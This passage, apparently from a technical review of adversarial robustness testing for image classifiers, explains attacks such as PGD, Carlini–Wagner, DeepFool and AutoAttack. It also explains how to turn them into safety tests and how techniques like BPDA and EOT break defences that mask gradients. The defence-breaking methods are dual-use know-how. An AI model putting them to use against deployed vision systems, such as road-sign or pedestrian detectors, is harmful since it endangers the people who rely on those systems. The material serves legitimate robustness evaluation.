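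Here $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient is kept at each step, and setting it to zero gives the basic iterative method. In the two-input example with steps of 1, plain PGD keeps jumping back and forth, but momentum with $\mu = 1$ goes from (1, 1) to (1, 0) and then, after projection, to the worst corner, (1, −1). With full access to a real network, momentum may not improve the attack. Against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images and the iterative attack on 100%, with or without momentum. Dong and colleagues report that images made with momentum fooled other models more often.

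**Targeted attacks** aim for a particular wrong class instead of any wrong class, so the steps lower the loss for that class. Kurakin and colleagues used them on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They stepped towards the least likely class, which produces mistakes such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane. Targeted attacks are also useful in safety testing, because some confusions between road signs are much more dangerous than others.

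Running a targeted attack on each wrong class can also make a better untargeted test. Gowal and colleagues describe a classifier with one input and three classes. The score for class 1 approaches the correct class's score towards the right edge of the budget but never exceeds it, while the score for class 2 does exceed it near the left edge. Plain PGD moves towards whichever wrong class scores higher at its starting point, so one random start finds the error half the time and two starts find it 75% of the time. Their method, MultiTargeted, runs the search once for each wrong class and always finds the error. They prove that this works for any linear classifier when the set of allowed changes is convex, as it is for the usual norm budgets. The CIFAR-10 challenge network is not linear, but adversarially trained networks are fairly close to linear around each image, and with equal compute MultiTargeted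 lowered accuracy there to 44.05%, against 44.51% for plain PGD. On the MNIST network, which is much less linear, plain PGD with more restarts did slightly better.

**The Carlini–Wagner loss** changes the quantity that the search climbs. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared several loss functions and found that the choice strongly affects how well an attack works. Their preferred one uses the logits $Z$, the raw scores before the network turns them into probabilities. For a target class $t$, the attack minimises

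$$\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

This becomes negative once the target has the highest score, and $\kappa$ sets how large the target's lead must be before the attack stops increasing it. The untargeted version lowers the margin $m$ from the example.

Logits help because the usual loss goes flat when a network is very confident. With two classes and a margin of $m$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and the size of its slope is about $e^{-m}$ when the margin is large. At a margin of 20, the slope is about two billionths. At 110, it is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computed gradient is zero and the search doesn't move. The slope of the margin itself doesn't shrink this way, which is why *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) recommends losses on logits. Defensive distillation had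 cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks fooled networks protected by it on every image they tried.

They were looking for the smallest change that works, but the same loss can be used in PGD with a fixed budget. It does not always make the attack stronger. On the MNIST network in the table above, 40 steps with this loss left accuracy at 94.0%, compared with 93.2% for the usual loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss is the most reliable on average but that no single loss is reliable for every model. Combining the usual loss with one of two logit-based losses in the same run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 to 1.39 points. AutoAttack goes further by combining several attacks into a standard set.

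**DeepFool** drops the budget and asks how small a change can be and still cause an error. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, it treats the model as linear around the current point, and takes the shortest step that would bring the score $f$ to zero if that were true. With $g$ for the gradient of the score at that point, the step is:

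$$-\frac{f}{\|g\|_2^2}\; g$$

DeepFool then repeats this step from the new point until the prediction changes. For the two-input model, taking the margin as $f$, the first step leads to about (0.96, 0.19), where the margin is still 0.28. The second leads to (1.06, 0.02), where the model's answer is wrong. The total change is 1.06 long, but the nearest error, at roughly (0.69, −0.37), is only 0.78 from the start. DeepFool is quick and finds real errors, but the distance it reports is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error.

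### When to stop searching

A common check on a PGD result is to add steps or restarts and see whether accuracy keeps falling. *MemLoss* (2025) uses 40 steps and 5 restarts, finds that more of either barely lowers accuracy, and concludes that the attack is close to its full strength. A result that fails this check is unreliable, but a plateau shows only that more of the same search finds little. On the CIFAR-10 networks that Gowal and colleagues tested, plain PGD also stopped improving as they added restarts, yet a single restart of MultiTargeted was more effective than hundreds of PGD restarts.

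Extra PGD restarts seem to leave the ranking of models mostly unchanged, but switching to a different loss seems more likely to alter it. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, ten-step PGD ranked 20 image encoders in nearly the same order with one restart as with five (a rank correlation above 0.97). *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) likewise reports that three random starts raised the attack's success rate but did not change the comparison between two kinds of network. When Gowal and colleagues switched from plain PGD to MultiTargeted, which uses a different loss, an ImageNet network with denoising blocks lost its lead over a standard one.

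Besides the final result, a tester can record the loss and the prediction at every step of a PGD run. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) asked which of these records distinguish robust models from fragile ones. He trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, in three ways: normally, against PGD with a budget of 0.1, and against PGD with a budget of 0.2.

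| Training | Unchanged images | PGD, budget 0.1 | PGD, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Against budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Against budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

He then tracked a single 20-step run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The average loss curves of the two adversarially trained models were nearly alike, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, even though their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differed by 60 points. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished the models better. The normal model mostly failed at the first step, the model trained at 0.1 failed at various steps, and the model trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly throughout the run.

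The contrast is weaker than it looks. Durgule recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two trained models score 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar losses are to be expected. The 60-point gap occurs at a budget for which he does not show the curves. Steps-to-failure also has a built-in advantage, because the share of images that never fail is the robust accuracy under that run. The count also depends on the settings, since the two-input model fails at step four with steps of 0.25 and at step eight with steps of 0.1. Within one fixed set-up, the count is still easy to record, and it distinguishes an image that fails at once from one that fails only at the last step, which robust accuracy counts as the same error.

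## Turning an attack into a safety test

Whether or not PGD finds an error, the result alone is not enough to decide whether the model is good enough to use. Suppose PGD makes a road-sign classifier misread 12 of 200 signs. Whether that is acceptable depends on which signs it misread, how much the attack changed the pixels, whether a person could still read the signs, and how many errors the maker had agreed to tolerate.

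To get a verdict, the tester has to add six things to the attack:

1. A requirement with a number in it. For example, the classifier must read at least 99% of stop signs correctly after any change of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel.
2. A sample of starting inputs. A search that starts only from photographs taken in sunshine tests nothing about night driving.
3. A budget, and a reason for it.
4. An oracle, the rule that decides whether an output counts as an error.
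5. A measure, which turns many separate results into one figure.
6. A stopping rule, which fixes how long the search runs on each image and how many images it covers.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (ETSI TR 104 066, 2024), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, groups the work under test generation, oracles and adequacy criteria. FGSM and PGD belong to test generation. The oracle is used to determine the verdict for each test case, and the adequacy criteria are used to measure progress and decide when to stop. ETSI leaves the requirement to the tester, who should set it before testing starts. It offers little help with choosing the perturbation budget. For FGSM, it calls for a change small enough to go undetected, but its example is the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on images of digits, where the change is easy to see.

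### The usual oracle, and when it is wrong

An image that PGD has just generated has no recorded correct answer to test against. One substitute ETSI lists is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond when the input changes. For example, sin(x) = sin(x + 2π), so a tester can check a sine program by comparing its outputs for x and x + 2π without knowing the correct value of either. The usual oracle for FGSM and PGD is the same kind of rule, that the label should not change when the perturbation stays within the budget.

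Testers can compare the model's output on the attacked image with the dataset label or with the model's own answer to the original image. The second comparison needs no labels, but a model that gives the same wrong answer both times will pass.

Either version fails if a change within the budget alters what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such changes to handwritten digits. Their automated method found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the budget. They also altered some images by hand. They asked people to label the results and counted a change as successful only if more than 70% agreed on a new digit. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, 21% of the automated images and 26% of the handmade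 ones met this standard. At 0.4, 37% and 88% did.

Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network at this budget of 0.3. If a model keeps its old answer on one of these altered digits, the usual oracle marks the answer correct, although most people would now call it wrong. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. The guarantee held throughout, but the label it protected was now wrong, and the network agreed with people on 60% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones.

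This matters less for a fragile model, which PGD can usually break without changing anything a person would notice. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) analyzes a simple mathematical example with one strong feature and many weak ones. Attacks on an ordinary classifier exploit the weak features and leave the true label unchanged, but attacks on a robust classifier have to change the strong feature, which can change the true label too. The oracle therefore becomes less reliable as the model becomes more robust.

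A perturbation budget is safe if it is below the smallest change that alters the right answer, but no formula gives that size for an arbitrary image. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with the oracle, the source of the correct labels, is as hard as solving the classification task. In practice, a tester can check a budget by asking people to label a sample of the changed images, with the original labels hidden and "can't tell" allowed as an answer.

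### Detection, segmentation and regression

An object detector draws boxes around objects and names them, so it can go wrong in more ways than a classifier. HEART is an open-source library from IBM for testing models for the US Department of Defense. Its *Glossary* lists failures such as "invisibility", where the detector no longer finds an object, and "denial of service", where it reports so many false objects that processing slows down or stops.

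A detector's box rarely matches the true one exactly, so the oracle needs a tolerance. This is usually a threshold on intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the true box is 100 pixels square, a predicted box of the same size scores 7,000/13,000, or 0.54, when it is 30 pixels too far to the right, and 0.48 when it is 35 pixels too far. With a threshold of 0.5, which is used in an example in the metrics code of HEART (2024), the first box is a hit and the second a miss.

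Mean average precision (mAP), the standard metric for object detectors, combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the detector finds, averaged over classes. Missing one pedestrian among thousands of objects barely changes mAP, so a safety requirement should also count the pedestrians that an attack makes the detector miss.

Segmentation models label every pixel, and scoring them by the percentage of correct pixels hides the same kind of failure. A distant pedestrian who covers 500 pixels of a one-megapixel image accounts for 0.05% of the score. Computing intersection over union separately for each class or person reveals the failure.

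With regression the output is a number, such as a steering angle, and almost any change to the input shifts it slightly. A definition from ETSI fits this case. It requires that whenever two inputs differ by no more than a set amount, their outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance. A tester can use PGD to look for violations by increasing the difference between the outputs instead of the loss. The tester also needs a limit on the distance from the correct angle. If the tolerance is 2 degrees and the model already steers 1.5 degrees too far left on the original image, an attack that pushes it another 1.9 degrees left stays within the tolerance but leaves the steering 3.4 degrees off.

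### Reasons for a budget

The smallest budget with a clear reason behind it is about one brightness level, which Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about sensor precision in 8-bit images supports. Few people would dispute that a model should tolerate changes this small, but the requirement is weak because a real camera's noise usually exceeds one level.

Human perception allows larger changes. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people notice that an image has been altered. People almost always missed the smallest changes, but they began to notice larger ones with some consistency at sizes still below the common benchmark budget of 8 out of 255. Invisibility might matter to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but a safety test only requires that the right answer stay the same after the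 change, so perception is more useful here as an upper limit.

Norms are also a poor measure of how noticeable a change is to people. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch recognisable. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) points out that the same change can be noticeable in one input and not in another, even though its norm is the same in both.

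The third source is measurement. The tester photographs a still scene many times, or compares a new lens with a worn one, and records how much the pixels differ. This seems the best basis for a safety test, since it ties the budget to something that happens to the product, but it is still easy to get wrong. If the 150,528 values of a colour photograph vary independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 levels, the largest single change in a photograph will typically be about 9 levels. A tester who wants the L-infinity budget to cover the noise therefore sets it at 9. PGD may then move every value by 9, an L2 change of about 3,500, which is about four and a half times the noise's L2 size of about 780.

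For larger disturbances, it is often better to search over the disturbance's parameters than over changes to individual pixels. Covering an exposure change that brightens the whole image by 30 levels would require an L-infinity budget of 30, which also allows changes that could invalidate the oracle. The test could vary a single brightness parameter instead. ETSI describes the same approach for rotating and shifting an image, which takes three parameters, few enough to try every combination on a grid.

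Testing at a single budget gives limited information about a model's robustness, whatever the reason for choosing that budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* recommends plotting robustness over a range of budgets, and Redgrave and Czajka test at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

### Three measures

Suppose a classifier gets eight out of ten images right. The smallest changes that cause errors on those eight are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 9 and 12 brightness levels. At a budget of 4 levels, the first five images fail.

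| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Images still right under attack, divided by all images | How often is the model right when the search does its worst? | 3/10 = 30% |
| Attack success rate | Right answers that the attack breaks, divided by answers right at the start | How easily does a right answer break? | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| Smallest successful perturbation | Size of the smallest change that causes an error, for each image | How much change does it take? | Median 3 levels |

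PGD with a fixed budget gives the first two. The third needs an attack that searches for the nearest error, such as DeepFool. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also distinguishes between these two kinds of attack. With the distances for every image, the tester can calculate robust accuracy at any budget. Here it would be 50% at a budget of 2 and 20% at a budget of 8.

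The names of these measures vary. HEART offers "robust accuracy", which is calculated over all images, and "adversarial accuracy", which counts only the images the model got right before the attack. Adversarial accuracy would be 37.5% in the example. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses a misclassification ratio that divides by all the attacked images, so it would be 70%.

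The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. If model A is right on 60 of 100 images and loses 12 under attack, its attack success rate is 20% and its robust accuracy is 48%. If model B is right on 95 and loses 38, its attack success rate is 40% and its robust accuracy is 57%. A looks better on attack success rate because that measure leaves out the 40 images A got wrong before the attack. Robust accuracy is usually the better choice for a safety requirement. All three measures make the model look safer than it is if the search is weak.

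### Weighting errors by severity

Robust accuracy counts every error as one. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) takes up the alternative, in which each confusion has its own cost. Write $C(y, k)$ for the cost of answering $k$ when the right answer is $y$, with zero for a correct answer. The quantity to estimate, over $N$ images, is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ C\big(y_i,\ f(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

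where $f$ is the model's answer. The maximum now runs over costs, so the tester can't just take an ordinary PGD run and weight the errors afterwards. An ordinary run stops at the first error, which may be a cheap one.

Suppose a test assigns a penalty of 2 for reading a stop sign as "give way" and 100 for reading it as a speed limit. Ordinary PGD breaks 30 of 100 stop signs, turning 28 into "give way" and 2 into speed limits, so the average penalty is 2.56 per sign. The tester then runs targeted attacks towards the speed limit, which succeed on 12 of those 30. The average penalty rises to 12.36, although robust accuracy is still 70%.

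The weight given to each kind of error has to come from people who know how the classifier will be used. *LADI v2* (Scheele, Picchione and Liu, 2024) describes a set of aerial photographs of disasters that first had four labels for the degree of damage to buildings. Classifiers were poor at telling the degrees apart. Staff at FEMA, the US emergency management agency, advised that the degree mattered less than whether a picture showed any damaged buildings, and the dataset's makers merged the labels. A table of error weights for this task should therefore put most of the weight on damage that the classifier misses entirely.

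### When to stop, and neuron coverage

Limits on steps and restarts end the search on a single image, but the test as a whole needs its own stopping rule. If the requirement allows errors on at most 1% of images, testing 299 randomly chosen images without finding an error shows with 95% confidence that the model meets it, since a model that fails on 1% of images would pass all 299 only about one time in twenty. If the tester allows one error, the number of images rises to 473. The tester has to choose the rule in advance, because adding images until the result looks good will sometimes produce a pass by luck.

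In ordinary software testing, the stopping rule is often coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. This works poorly for neural networks, where almost any input runs the same lines of code. *DeepXplore* proposed neuron coverage instead, which Huang and colleagues describe as the neural-network variant of statement coverage. A neuron, meaning one unit of the network, counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one input in the test set $T$:

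$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\big|\{\,n : \text{output}(n,x) > t \ \text{for some}\ x\in T\,\}\big|}{\text{number of neurons}}$$

If one input activates neurons 1 and 2 of a four-neuron network and another activates 2 and 3, coverage is 75%. ETSI's version of the formula appears to contain a mistake, because it counts a neuron only if it exceeds the threshold for every input. Coverage in this example would then be 25%, and adding tests could lower that figure but never raise it. Later variants divide each neuron's range into sections and count how many the tests reach, or count neuron outputs outside the range seen in training.

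*DeepXplore* argues for neuron coverage on the grounds that it can distinguish between test sets that code coverage cannot. All 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggests that a standard test set leaves a substantial part of each network untested.

Activating more of a model's neurons does not necessarily find more faults or lead to better models. Yang and colleagues repeated and extended an earlier study that had cast doubt on whether it does. They used DeepHunter, a tool that alters images by blurring, rotating and similar operations, and kept the misclassified images that activated new neurons. As they added more of these images to the training data, coverage rose, but none of their measures of model quality improved steadily. Retraining on images that fooled the model without raising coverage worked about as well,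 with no significant difference on any of eleven measures. PGD and FGSM also produced a significantly higher share of errors than DeepHunter.

That last comparison is a little unfair because PGD is designed to find errors, while DeepHunter is designed to increase coverage. The retraining result is more damaging to DeepHunter, though finding no significant difference does not prove that the two kinds of image are equally useful. However, DeepHunter found errors that training on PGD or FGSM examples failed to repair, so its image operations may be useful even if its coverage score is not.

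*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found much the same for language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. Coverage did track the variety of a test set, giving the expected result in 26 of 33 configurations under one definition of variety and 30 of 33 under another.

Neuron coverage can therefore help a tester notice that the starting images are too alike, but it has little support as a stopping rule for robustness tests. ETSI says testers should not rely on coverage metrics alone and suggests stopping when a direct measure of robustness meets a goal set beforehand.

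### A case from the HEART library

HEART's *Projected Gradient Descent* lists runs of the attack on two classifiers for the LADI v2 photographs. HEART publishes the results to help testers plan for time and memory use, but also reports accuracy.

| Classifier | Images | Hardware | Accuracy before | Accuracy under PGD | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | CPU | 81.39% | 46.4% | 3,522 |
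| Small | 1,000 | GPU | 81.39% | 46.6% | 1,370 |
| Small | 10,000 | CPU | 83.46% | 46.84% | 32,945 |
| Small | 10,000 | GPU | 81.28% | 46.3% | 1,706 |
| Large | 1,000 | GPU | 82.02% | 33.57% | 5,186 |

In the second row, the attack took a modest 23 minutes and cut the small classifier's accuracy by about 35 percentage points, to 46.6%. It's unclear whether the classifier did badly, because HEART's page gives no budget, norm, step size or number of steps. If the budget was one brightness level, the result is alarming, since ordinary camera noise is often larger. If it was 25 levels, 46.6% would be so high for a network with no defence that the attack itself would be the first thing to suspect.

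The page doesn't define accuracy either, and that has to be settled before anyone computes a confidence interval. The 81.39% can't be the share of 1,000 images classified correctly, because that share would be a multiple of 0.1%. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Model Card for MITLL/LADI-v2-classifier-small*, the model gives twelve separate yes-or-no answers per image, such as whether there is flooding or a damaged road. Lightning AI's *Accuracy*, which documents the function that HEART's accuracy code wraps, lists a separate setting for models of this kind. The figure is most likely the share of the 12,000 answers that are correct, and 9,767 of 12,000 rounds to 81.39%.

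On that reading, the average number of correct answers per image fell from 9.8 out of twelve to 5.6. The number of images with all twelve correct is unknown and could be close to zero.

The interval also depends on the reading. Treating the 12,000 answers as independent gives 46.6% plus or minus 0.9 points. That is probably too narrow, because each altered image produces twelve answers at once, so the proper unit is the image. Each image scores between 0 and 1, and an average of 0.466 limits how much those scores can vary, so the margin for 1,000 independent images is at most about 3.1 points. Calculating the actual margin requires each image's score. It could exceed 3.1 points if many of the images came from the same flights, and Scheele and colleagues note that one of the cameras in use takes pictures at regular intervals over a grid.

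HEART's figures were also probably measured on images used to train the classifier. MIT Lincoln Laboratory trained this version on the whole dataset, including the test images, and recommends a separate "reference" version for reproducing its published results. The runs aren't fully consistent with each other, either. Processing ten times as many images took nine times as long on the CPU but only a quarter longer on the GPU, and accuracy on unchanged images differs by two points between the two 10,000-image runs, a difference the attacks could not have caused.

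A beginner's exercise from the same library is easier to interpret because readers can see its settings and their limitations. HEART's *How to Simulate White Box Attacks* runs PGD on ten drone images for 100 steps of 0.1 each, with a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 brightness levels. Accuracy falls from 80% to zero, and the average L2 change is 33.1 out of a possible 38.8. Ten images are far too few to judge the model, and 25 levels is a large budget. Each step is also as large as the whole budget, the setting that made PGD jump back and forth in the two-input example, so a reader could rerun the attack with smaller steps.

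## When a model passes only because the attack failed

If PGD fails to break an image, either no change within the budget causes an error, or such a change exists and PGD missed it. Robust accuracy counts the image as a pass in both cases, which is why it is only an upper bound on the true figure, the share of images that no allowed change can break. (Formal verification gives a lower bound.)

Adding attacks can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy if the tester combines the results image by image. Suppose attack A breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten, and attack B breaks images 3 to 7. Robust accuracy is 60% under A alone and 50% under B alone. Together the attacks break images 1 to 7, so the combined robust accuracy is 30%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends reporting this combined figure.

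For the two networks that Mądry and colleagues published, the bound was fairly tight, since far more searching lowered it by only one to one and a half points. The bound can be almost meaningless under gradient masking, where a model still makes errors but its gradients don't help an attack find them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of these defences claimed robustness against attackers with full access but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the other partly.

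Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen more defences from leading conferences. By then nearly all designers were testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. All thirteen still failed against better adaptive attacks.

### How the search fails

**Non-differentiable steps** leave the attack with no gradient to follow. Suppose a model rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Pixels at 108 and 109 both become 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the image. Yet raising a pixel from 108 to 113 makes it round to 128, which may be enough to cause an error.

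Athalye and colleagues get past such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The method runs the real model, including the rounding, on the forward pass, then replaces the rounding on the backward pass with a smooth function that has a similar output. This function is often the identity, whose derivative is 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. They used BPDA against JPEG compression, which some researchers had proposed as a defence. Many products compress images for other reasons, so a tester can run into this problem in a model that nobody tried to defend.

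Some models are differentiable almost everywhere, but their outputs jump so often that the gradient is a poor guide to how the model behaves a short distance away. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image. With this gradient, a 100-step attack reduced the accuracy of the plain version of the defence from a reported 13.1% to zero.

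**Randomness** makes the gradient differ from one run to the next. If a model randomly resizes each image before classifying it, a gradient computed for one size may be of little use for another. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over $n$ random draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ at every step:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x\,\text{loss}\big(f_{r_i}(x),\,y\big)$$

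The designers of one such defence had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though they counted an attack on an image as successful only if the model misclassified it in all ten trials.

Randomness can also cause errors without any attack. Tramèr and colleagues found a classifier of handwritten digits that misread unchanged images 5% to 10% of the time, depending on its random draws. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the model got it wrong. At 5% per attempt, an error is more likely than not within 14 attempts, and a camera that takes 30 frames a second captures that many images in half a second.

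**A saturated loss**, which is flat because the network is very confident, also stops the search. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a CIFAR-10 network where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. They divided all the logits by a constant, which restored the gradient, and the PGD attack that had failed began to work. The division didn't change any predictions because it kept the scores in the same order.

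Rounding error can also make an attack fail when a model applies steps that cancel out on paper. One defence combined several networks using error-correcting codes. Its program squashed each output into the range from 0 to 1, then took logarithms repeatedly. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing and one of the logarithms and switched to the Carlini–Wagner loss. Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 57% to under 20%.

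**Returning the last point** of a run loses any error the search found earlier and then moved past. HEART advises returning the best point on the path. When Tramèr and colleagues accepted an error from any step, targeted each wrong class in turn and used five random starts, the error-correcting defence's accuracy fell below 5%.

**Too few steps**, or steps that are too small, can account for all of a model's apparent robustness. A defence called ensemble diversity had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.01, against an attack of ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues started with the same attack and strengthened it one change at a time.

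| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Add an attack that starts from a distant error and moves towards the original image | 5% |
| Repeat that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Running the attack past 250 steps made no difference, so a tester who looked only for a plateau would have stopped at 10%. Fooling the model on the last few images required a different kind of search.

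### How far accuracy fell

The size of the drop varied considerably. All budgets in this table use the L-infinity norm on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Defence | Data and budget | Reported accuracy | After the new attack | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel into a row of zeros and ones), with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
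| PixelDefend (a generative model cleans the image first) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (one detector per class) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference (blends the image with random others) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |

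Mixup inference lost only about 13 points, but the network underneath it scored 42.5% without the blending, so the defence had added almost nothing.

Two of the nine defences from 2018, both forms of adversarial training, did not rely on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not refute either one's claims. The network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy under attacks with a budget of 0.031.

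Some of the other defences made adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training reached only 30% accuracy under attack, well below adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding masks gradients, which probably weakened the attack used in training as well as the one used in testing, so the network never learned to resist a strong attack.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, but they chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result can't be used to estimate how often robustness claims are false. It is still serious because most of the designers had tried to break their own defences. Many had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, or added terms to the loss until the search could no longer optimise it. The successful attacks were simpler and stayed close to ordinary gradient descent on the complete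 model, with a loss that accurately measured the attack's success.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to work without tuning for each model. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four.

| Part | What it does | Length of search | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with the usual loss | Raises the loss, adjusting its own step size | 100 steps | A badly chosen step size |
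| Auto-PGD with a logit-ratio loss | Aims at nine wrong classes in turn | 100 steps per class | A saturated loss, or a wrong class that plain PGD overlooks |
| FAB, a boundary attack | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 100 steps per class | Errors missed by searches that climb a loss |
| Square Attack | Changes random square patches, using only the model's outputs | 5,000 queries | Masked gradients |

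Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget, long enough to cross the allowed region in one move, and adds some momentum. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found. The large early steps explore widely, and the smaller later steps refine the result. The tester sets only the number of steps.

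The second version replaces the usual loss with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Write $a$ for the logit of the correct class, $b$ for the highest logit of any wrong class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ for the highest and third-highest logits overall. Then

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{b - a}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 5. The DLR is −2/5 = −0.4, and the cross-entropy loss is about 0.13. If every logit is a hundred times larger, the DLR is still −0.4, but the cross-entropy loss is around $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The DLR doesn't depend on the scale of the logits because it divides by a gap between them, whereas the Carlini–Wagner loss scales with them. The DLR needs at least three classes, and the targeted version that AutoAttack uses needs four, so testing a two-class classifier, such as one that labels images "pedestrian"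 or "no pedestrian", requires a different loss.

FAB works much like DeepFool but also tries to stay close to the original image. An image counts as broken if the change FAB finds fits the budget. Square Attack doesn't need a gradient. It tries a random patch, keeps it if the model's output gets closer to an error, and tries another.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. Most of the improvement over PGD seems to come from changing the loss. On 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness, the best fixed-step PGD with the usual loss left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD left 54.00% with the same loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss.

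AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench listed more than 120 defences, each with its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack had achieved. The second figure is the better one for choosing a model because it is the tighter bound. Scores are comparable only for the same dataset, norm and budget. AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) calls it the community standard and bases all its robust accuracies on it.

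Croce and Hein proposed their AutoAttack suite as a minimum test. It had been tested on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and had only partly broken two that they broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to a model that rejects suspicious inputs. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated suite can be enough, because for any fixed attack somebody can build a fragile model that defeats it.

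### A model that gives AutoAttack the wrong target

Dummy-class defences are a recent example. A classifier with ten classes gets twenty outputs, pairing each class with a dummy, such as "cat" with "dummy cat". During training, the classifier learns to assign adversarial images of cats to "dummy cat". In use, the program converts "dummy cat" to "cat", so either output counts as a correct answer.

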